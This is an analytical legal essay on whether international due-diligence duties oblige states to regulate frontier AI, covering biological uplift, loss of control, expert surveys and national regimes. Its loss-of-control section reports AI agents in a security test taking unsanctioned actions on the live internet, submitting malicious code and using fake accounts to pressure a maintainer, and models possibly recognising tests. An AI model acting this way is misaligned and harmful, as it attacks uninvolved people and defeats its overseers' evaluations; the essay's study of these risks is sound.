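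The fear is that a model could give an untrained person the practical help needed to make a dangerous virus. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1 per cent of the questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts.

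Safeguards may not last either. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a study on removing dangerous material from the training data of open models that work with proteins. AISI found that this was effective and selective but might not last if someone trained the model further.

An AI model's ability to answer questions about viruses does not show that it can help a novice make one. The research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices. For eight weeks they attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, a difference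 that could easily be due to chance.

The trial is the strongest reason to doubt the biological risk, but so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a real benefit from using AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best, and it provides little evidence about small teams with some scientific training, who are arguably the more worrying case.

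Together these studies are plausible indications of risk. The virology test is reliable evidence that models contain knowledge that would help someone cause an outbreak, but whether that knowledge would lead to one is still uncertain. The possible harm is extremely severe, which would strengthen the argument for a demanding response once the duty applies.

### Loss of human control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The closest documented event happened in July 2026, during a test in which AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times across several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

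The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI 2026). AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

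AISI's researchers then ran simulated copies of the test to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, in its written reasoning, often treated its targets as part of a simulation without valid grounds. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

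Several facts limit what this incident shows. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer quoted by SecurityBrief UK, describes the incident as goal-seeking behaviour and not loss of control in the popular sense, which is fair, since AISI did stop the agents. But a state assessing the risk would care less about the label than about an agent with a routine task having attacked strangers.

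Such behaviour also seems to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But one of the four cases, from January 2026, went unnoticed until August because an earlier search missed the relevant transcripts. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would undermine safety research and found no confirmed sabotage.

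Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement may come from better training or from the models becoming more likely to recognise a test. If the models are recognising tests more often, good test results are weaker evidence of safety.

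None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined that judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

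The researchers' review was relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Still, their reason for agreeing that the risk is low, which is that models are limited, matters in law. The Court requires states to consider the risks that current activities might pose in the future, and a risk that is low for this reason will not stay low as models improve.

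In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the same report, on AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more sceptical in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Many forecasts of a sudden loss of control assume that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers also expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI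 transforms society, whatever the models can do.

On that view, a sudden catastrophe is less likely but still possible. Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, take self-improving AI seriously enough to measure progress towards it, and want society to become more resilient to AI risks. A government could cite them against the most alarming forecasts, but hardly as evidence that the risk needs no investigation.

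How the evidence is graded therefore depends on which harm a complaining state alleges. There is reliable evidence that current AI agents sometimes act against outsiders without permission. For a catastrophe that nobody could stop, there are only plausible indications: small-scale misbehaviour, rising capabilities, and evaluators' inability to confidently rule out the danger.

### What could stand in for the IPCC

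For AI, the nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its mandate is to review the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks, without recommending policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026.

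That edition found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI, and that an AI agent in one competition had identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It reported that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. It also found that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. It concluded that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

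More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report. Governments do not approve its text, and the writers have the final say. This protects the report from political bargaining, but a state could more easily disown its findings in court. By contrast, governments accept IPCC summaries line by line, so they would struggle to dismiss them later as fringe science.

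The International AI Safety Report also has no equivalent of the IPCC's confidence levels. When experts disagree, it mostly describes their views in words. A judge who reads that opinions on loss of control vary widely cannot tell from that how strong each side's evidence is.

A second candidate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

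The panel has a stronger link to governments than the International AI Safety Report, since almost every state has a vote in the body that appoints it. But governments do not approve its findings line by line either, and its founding resolution does not prescribe a scale for expressing confidence. The opposition of the United States, which hosts many of the leading developers, would also make it harder to present the panel's conclusions as common ground.

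Neither body can fully solve the problem of access. Anyone can check the published papers behind an IPCC report, but much of the important evidence on frontier models is inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still cannot test conclusions that rest on the redacted evidence.

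Companies' own assessments are a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims, for instance calling one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely". It also lists ways it might be wrong, such as models having stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. This is more candid than a court might expect, but Anthropic is still assessing its own product. An outside evaluator working across companies would be more persuasive. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

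The lack of an IPCC for AI matters most at the highest level of evidence, where a claimant must show that the evidence is generally recognised. It matters less at lower levels, because the Court asked for the best *available* science, which for a new technology may be a handful of careful studies. One good experiment can be reliable evidence, and an indication can be plausible while experts still disagree about it.

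### What surveys of experts show

Since no body has graded the risk, people often cite surveys. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent put that chance at 10 per cent or more. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

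*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) compared experts with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI expert saw a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

These numbers are opinions, and neither group has a good record on AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters in that project had given this only a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent.

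A court should therefore not adopt any of these percentages as the probability of harm. The surveys are more useful as evidence that concern about catastrophe extends beyond a fringe. If a large share of a profession sees at least a one-in-ten chance that its own work will end in disaster, a government could not easily call the danger fanciful. It would still need to know the basis for that concern, and the tests and incidents are better evidence of this.

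### Why courts do not multiply

The Court did not say how to combine the probability of harm with its severity. The obvious way is to multiply them. If danger A has a 50 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, and danger B has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing 100,000 units, the expected harm is 50 units for A and 100 for B.

| Danger | Probability | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
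| A | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| B | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |

On this calculation B is twice as serious as A, although B will almost certainly never happen. A might stand for a wave of ordinary cyberattacks and B for an engineered pandemic.

The calculation is only as reliable as its probability estimates. If the true chance of B is 0.01 per cent, its expected harm falls to 10, and A becomes five times as serious as B. Experts and superforecasters differed almost eightfold on the probability of extinction, so the answer would depend mostly on which group the judge believed. There is also no agreed unit for comparing a death with a week without electricity.

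Multiplying probability by harm also makes it easy to win by exaggerating. Anyone could allege a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units of harm, and the expected harm of 1,000 units would exceed that of both dangers. The requirement of plausible indications prevents this, because a claimant has to produce some evidence for a danger before its size counts.

Courts mostly ask about conduct instead. They ask whether an informed government could have foreseen this kind of harm, how bad it would be, and whether anyone could repair it. They also ask what the government knew, what it could have found out, and what it could reasonably have done with the means it had. Judges can answer these questions on evidence about A and B separately, without first deciding which is worse, although the answers don't produce a single number and two judges might disagree. A could trigger the duty because harm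 is likely, and B could also trigger it because the harm would be disastrous.

### Where precaution would have to carry the argument

The United Nations' regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC) says in *Climate* that the precautionary principle "applies in full" in the Court's opinion. This overstates the principle's importance. The well-documented danger already supported the stringent standard, so states would probably have owed the same diligence without the principle.

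The evidence on AI risk could justify a duty to act under ordinary prevention only for cyberattacks and perhaps for small-scale misbehaviour by agents. For engineered pandemics and catastrophic loss of control, a claimant would have to rely almost entirely on precaution. The climate opinions do not show how far precaution alone can support such a duty, because neither court had to decide that question.

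A supporter of the duty can reply that the "plausible indications" test was written for this kind of situation. The Seabed Chamber devised it for deep-sea mining, an industry that had hardly begun and whose effects nobody could measure. The test would have no purpose if it applied only where the science was already strong.

The history of climate science supports the reply. The United Nations text of the Court's opinion quotes the declaration of the 1979 First World Climate Conference, where experts wrote that it "appears plausible" that more carbon dioxide would gradually warm the lower atmosphere. Nine years later the General Assembly still wrote only of "emerging evidence". Today's evidence on catastrophic AI risks is arguably closer to the climate evidence of 1979 than to that in the IPCC's latest reports. A state that waited for equally strong evidence on AI would repeat the delay that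 precaution is meant to prevent.

But the comparison favours the sceptic in one respect. In 1979 scientists could already say that atmospheric carbon dioxide had risen by about 15 per cent in a century, and understood how it traps heat. Nobody has a comparable measurement or theory for loss of control of AI. Researchers can count how often an agent misbehaves in a test, but they cannot calculate from those counts how likely a disaster is.

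The reply seems right that the duty arises, but weaker on how much the duty demands. All three AI risks meet the threshold of plausible indications, so a government could not defend complete inaction by pointing to scientific disagreement. But the Court's reasons for the stringent standard fit AI poorly, because only a few states host frontier developers, even if all are exposed to the results, and the gravest AI risks are heavily disputed. The severity of those risks is a good argument for high diligence, but a claimant would have to make that argument rather than simply cite the climate opinions.

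## What a state hosting AI developers would have to do

Suppose that the duty of prevention covers harm from AI, and that plausible indications of danger have triggered it. A wealthy state with experienced regulators hosts a frontier developer that will start training a new model in three months. In tests, the company's current model sometimes broke into outside computers without permission, and it solved laboratory problems that most virologists cannot. The engineers expect the next model to be much more capable. They cannot tell whether it will be dangerous, but if it is, the damage could occur in any country. The state has no laws specific to AI, only its ordinary civil and criminal law.

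### The Court's requirements applied to one training run

The host state would first need legislation. In paragraph 281, the International Court of Justice requires a national system that includes laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism. For an AI developer, that means at least a statute requiring the company to tell a public authority about the planned training, assess the dangers and adopt safeguards. Ordinary liability law would not be enough, because it mostly takes effect after damage occurs, and a victim abroad may have no practical way to sue. A private promise from the company would not be enough either, just as the Seabed Chamber found a private contract insufficient.

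The statute would have to apply before the company releases the model. A thief could copy the model during training, and the company may use it for its own research long before any customer sees it.

It is less certain that the state must require a licence. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles call for prior authorisation of every activity they cover, but the Court did not make licensing a general requirement. A state could argue that compulsory reporting with a power to intervene serves the same purpose. That argument seems right if the authority has enough time to act before training starts.

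Enforcement would require specialists who understand test results, a right to inspect the company, and penalties large enough to matter to a very rich business. If a state could easily afford a staff of fifty, an office of five that only receives and files reports would not be enough.

The duty to pursue scientific information would probably change the state's behaviour most. Companies hold much of the evidence about their models, and reading their published summaries would not be enough, so the state would have to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence. It would then need its own experts or independent evaluators to test the models at several points during training.

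A threshold based on computing power would not be enough either. Tech Policy Press calls such a threshold a screen, not a definition of risk, because a company can plan its training to stay below it or improve a model after training with little extra computing. It recommends adding tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for later changes to the model, and incident reporting.

International standards offer the host state little help so far. The Court accepts that relevant standards may come from non-binding norms and recommended technical practices as well as treaties. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*), but those words are too vague to judge a training run by. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen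 AI companies made more specific commitments. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels. A state that let a company ignore its own promise would have to justify that decision.

Because the state is wealthy, it cannot plead a lack of staff or money. It must try harder than a poor state would, but it does not have to guarantee success, because even a wealthy state cannot use a safeguard that nobody has invented. A developing country that only rents out a data centre to a foreign developer would have a lighter duty, perhaps only to ask what the company is training and to pass on any warning signs.

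Precaution would require the government to act before scientists agree. With three months left, it could require the company to secure the model against theft, pause at set points for testing, and stop if the model reached a defined level of dangerous capability. These conditions would probably delay the project by weeks, so they would be fairly easy to defend as cost-effective. A government that only set up a committee to report in two years would have a much weaker defence.

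The state must also ensure that someone assesses the risks before training begins. The Court's example of "downstream effects" suggests that the assessment should cover what happens if somebody steals the model or misuses it after release. An assessment that considered only domestic users would be inadequate, because the duty concerns harm to other states.

Finally, the state may have to notify and consult other governments. Because an AI model could affect almost any country, and not just neighbours as a chemical plant near a border might, the state could send a general warning through the United Nations or share test results with other governments' AI institutes. The Commission's 2001 articles allow a state to withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, provided that it co-operates in good faith and shares as much as it can. The state could therefore keep the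 model's design secret, but it could hardly justify concealing a serious danger found in its tests. Since the Court treats procedural duties as separate obligations, a state that failed to notify or consult could be in breach even if its safety rules were excellent.

### Existing laws compared with these requirements

None of the main regimes in force in December 2026 meets all these requirements. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, restrict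 or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The Act's main weakness as a way to meet a duty owed to other states is that it protects the European market, as a consumer protection law would. Commission guidance applies the risk duties from the start of the main training run, but only to models that a company will place on that market. A company that trained a model only for its own research might escape them. The Act also defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union, so a danger only to people elsewhere might not count.

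California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some dangers that the European rules might miss. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law defines catastrophic risk by the number of deaths or the amount of damage, wherever they occur. Under the rules of attribution, California's conduct is treated as that of the United States, so the law would count in the country's favour.

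SB 53 does not require approval before training or release, and it gives officials no power to stop either. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than eleven minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

China has stronger controls, but they mainly address unlawful or politically unacceptable content. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A national framework from September 2025 covers misuse and loss of control, but it is only guidance. Because China already requires security assessments, it would find it hard to argue that it lacked the means to supervise developers.

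The federal regime in the United States is the hardest to assess. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to Just Security, the order does not create mandatory licensing and could not lawfully have done so without authority from Congress. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credits the order with providing the basic structure of a workable regime but regrets that participation is voluntary.

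The government has used more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would initially limit its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary in name only.

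That practice would count towards due diligence, which depends on what a state does and not on what it calls its policy. If officials tested every frontier model before release and no company dared refuse, the United States could claim much of the benefit of a licensing law. But it would have trouble proving this. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only a select group of companies would know the details. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that it is unclear which models the framework covers, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could obstruct the consultation that due diligence sometimes requires.

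The order against Anthropic is also poor evidence of a functioning system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed a report that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, and the government had no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model. Such a ban does little to protect people abroad from an American who misuses the model. Still, the order shows that the government can stop a release within days, so the United States could not easily claim in a later case that it lacked the means.

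The framework also leaves out open models, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so a state worried about irreversible harm would have particular reason to examine it beforehand.

According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Unless that happens, a company could abandon its audits without penalty under the accord.

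| Regime | Duties before release | Power to stop a release | Harm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models intended for the European market | Yes | Covered only indirectly |
| California's SB 53 | Publication and reporting | No | Included in the definition of catastrophic risk |
| China's interim measures | Assessment and registration of public services | Yes | Not the main concern |
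| US federal framework | Voluntary access for the government | Exercised in June 2026 through export controls | Unclear, because the framework is secret |

None of these regimes clearly requires a government to warn other states before a dangerous training run. The closest arrangement is a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the United States took steps to set up with China in September 2026. It would help after something had gone wrong, but it involves only those two governments.

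Any constitutional obstacles to stricter rules would not excuse the United States internationally, because a state cannot justify breaching an international obligation by pointing to its own law. Such obstacles would still be good reasons to draft a law carefully. Congress would probably have to authorise a licensing system. If courts treat publishing a model as protected speech, the system would also need clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review.

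### Whether a company's own pause counts

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. He added that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

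The delay does not by itself help the United States show diligence. The Court examines the state's own conduct, and no official ordered the delay, checked it or could have prevented the company from ending it early. If a chemical company closes its plant for six weeks to repair a faulty valve, the public is safer, but an inspector who has never visited the plant has still not done the job.

A company's pause can still affect what its government has to do. If the danger is lower during the pause, the state may need fewer emergency measures. The state could also make the pause part of its own regulatory system, for instance by requiring the company to show that it had fixed the problem before resuming. After Anthropic's voluntary delay, a government would also find it harder to argue that no developer could survive a six-week wait.

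Relying on such decisions is risky. When Anthropic slowed its work earlier in 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to go public. A company in that position may sincerely want to be careful but still have strong reasons to resume early.

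One company's pause also leaves its rivals free to continue. A report summarised by Fudan University proposes that leading laboratories in several countries suspend work together, subject to verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less. A state can solve part of this problem by applying the same rule to every developer in its jurisdiction, which no company can do.

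Amodei does not present voluntary action as sufficient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and control over the pace of development. If Congress passed such a law and funded its enforcement, the United States would meet much more of the Court's list.

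### Whether the duty can require a halt

Neither climate opinion required emissions to stop at once. ITLOS (2024) held that states must reduce existing pollution and eventually prevent it, and the ICJ (2025) wrote only that licensing fossil fuels "may" be wrongful. A government could cite both opinions to argue that due diligence requires it to regulate an activity but never to prohibit it.

That argument leaves out why the courts accepted gradual reductions. Every economy depends on activities that release greenhouse gases, and ending them all at once would itself cause great harm. Postponing a training run that has not begun would cost one company money and delay the model and any benefits it might bring, but it would not shut down hospitals or leave homes without heat.

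The law on prevention already provides for halting hazardous activities. If a state must require authorisation for such an activity, it must be able to refuse, or the authorisation would be a formality. Under the Commission's 2001 articles, a state that has failed to notify another state of a risk must also, if the other state asks during the consultations that follow, take feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time.

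The argument for a compulsory halt starts from the premise that a state may choose only among adequate measures. If strict testing, better security and a halt would each reduce the danger enough, the state can choose the cheapest. But if the new model could cause irreversible harm, no known test would reliably reveal the danger, and no safeguard would contain it, then testing and security would not be adequate, and a halt might be the only measure left.

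This situation could plausibly arise. METR's researchers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were not capable enough. If a future model were capable enough before anyone had developed reliable safeguards, its host state could face this situation.

The reply is that due diligence never requires states to pursue safety regardless of what they must give up. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures, and under the Commission's articles, states seeking a fair balance are to weigh the risk against the activity's social, economic and technical advantages. AI has large potential benefits in medicine and science, which Amodei stresses. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He believes companies can build AI safely, and writes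 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

AI's potential benefits are a serious argument against restraining developers, but a much stronger one against a permanent ban than against a delay. If a model could speed up medical research, a six-month halt would postpone that progress by about six months, while a catastrophe could not be undone. A state would still have to consider people who might die waiting for a treatment, so whether a delay was justified would depend on how strong the evidence of danger was.

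The fear that rivals would continue is harder to answer. If another country immediately trained an equally dangerous model, a halt by the host state might achieve too little to be cost-effective. However, the Court rejected a similar excuse in its 2007 genocide judgment. It held that a state with a duty to prevent genocide cannot escape responsibility by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. The comparison has limits, since the duty to prevent genocide is exceptionally strong. But the host state would at least have to seek an agreement with its rivals before using their conduct as an excuse.

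On balance, the duty could require a temporary halt, but only if the possible harm were grave and irreversible, there were real evidence of it, and no less drastic measure would be adequate. The state would also have to use the time to investigate, since a halt without research would not reduce the uncertainty. In the example, the host state could probably meet its duty by attaching strict conditions to the training run. It would have to halt the run if the company could not meet those conditions, or if early tests showed that they did not work.

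A permanent ban would be much harder to derive from due diligence. States have usually created lasting prohibitions by treaty, as they did for biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. A treaty can also bind rivals at the same time and provide for inspections.

### How a court could come to decide

No government appears to have proposed asking an international court about AI. The General Assembly would be the obvious body to do so, because the United Nations Charter allows it to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on any legal question. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the Assembly already affirmed in a December 2024 resolution that international law applies at every stage of military AI's life cycle.

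The Assembly could request an opinion despite opposition from the United States or China. In 1994 it requested the Court's opinion on nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. A large majority of states will sometimes act against American wishes on AI, as they did when they appointed the scientific panel, though many of them might be less willing to support a legal challenge.

A specialised agency of the United Nations would have a narrower right to request an advisory opinion. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because the question fell outside the organisation's activities. The International Telecommunication Union would probably meet the same objection if it asked about engineered viruses.

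If the Assembly asked only about environmental damage from AI, the Court could repeat its climate opinion without resolving the main uncertainty, which is whether the duty of prevention extends beyond the environment. It would be more useful to ask what states must do to prevent private AI developers from causing significant harm to people, property or infrastructure in other states, because the judges would then have to decide that issue.

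Asking the Court would also be risky for supporters of a wider duty. It might hold that the duty covers only environmental harm, which would weaken an argument that lawyers can now make freely. Or it might reach no clear answer. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the judges split seven to seven on the central point, and the president's casting vote produced a conclusion that left open whether using the weapons could be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. The judges would also have no scientific record on AI comparable to the one the IPCC provided on climate change.

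A case between states could lead to a binding judgment. The claimant could also ask for binding provisional measures, which might come sooner. To obtain an order suspending a training run, it would have to show that the Court probably had jurisdiction, that the rights it claimed were plausible, and that there was an urgent risk of irreparable damage. The 1999 tuna order is an encouraging precedent for the claimant because it was made while the science was still in dispute. But the parties to that case agreed on the basic danger, whereas a host state would probably deny that its developer's model was dangerous at all.

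Jurisdiction is the larger obstacle. The United States no longer accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. In 2005, after losing cases about the rights of arrested foreigners, it also withdrew from the protocol under which those cases had reached the Court. China told the United Nations in 1972 that it did not recognise the previous government's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. It has not made its own declaration since, and it usually opts out of treaty clauses that would send disputes to the Court. A case against either country would therefore need that country's consent or a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute.

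The United States has accepted one other procedure, which allows states to complain to the Human Rights Committee about breaches of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state could use it to raise the right to life. But the Committee cannot issue a binding judgment, and the United States denies that the treaty protects people outside US territory. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

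The United Kingdom would be easier to sue. It hosts Google DeepMind, a leading developer, and accepts the Court's general jurisdiction with some exceptions. One exception covers disputes with current and former Commonwealth members, including many of the small island states that led the climate campaign. Other claimants must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction and give six months' notice of the claim. If the host state in the example had the same notice rule, its developer could start training three months before anyone could file a case.
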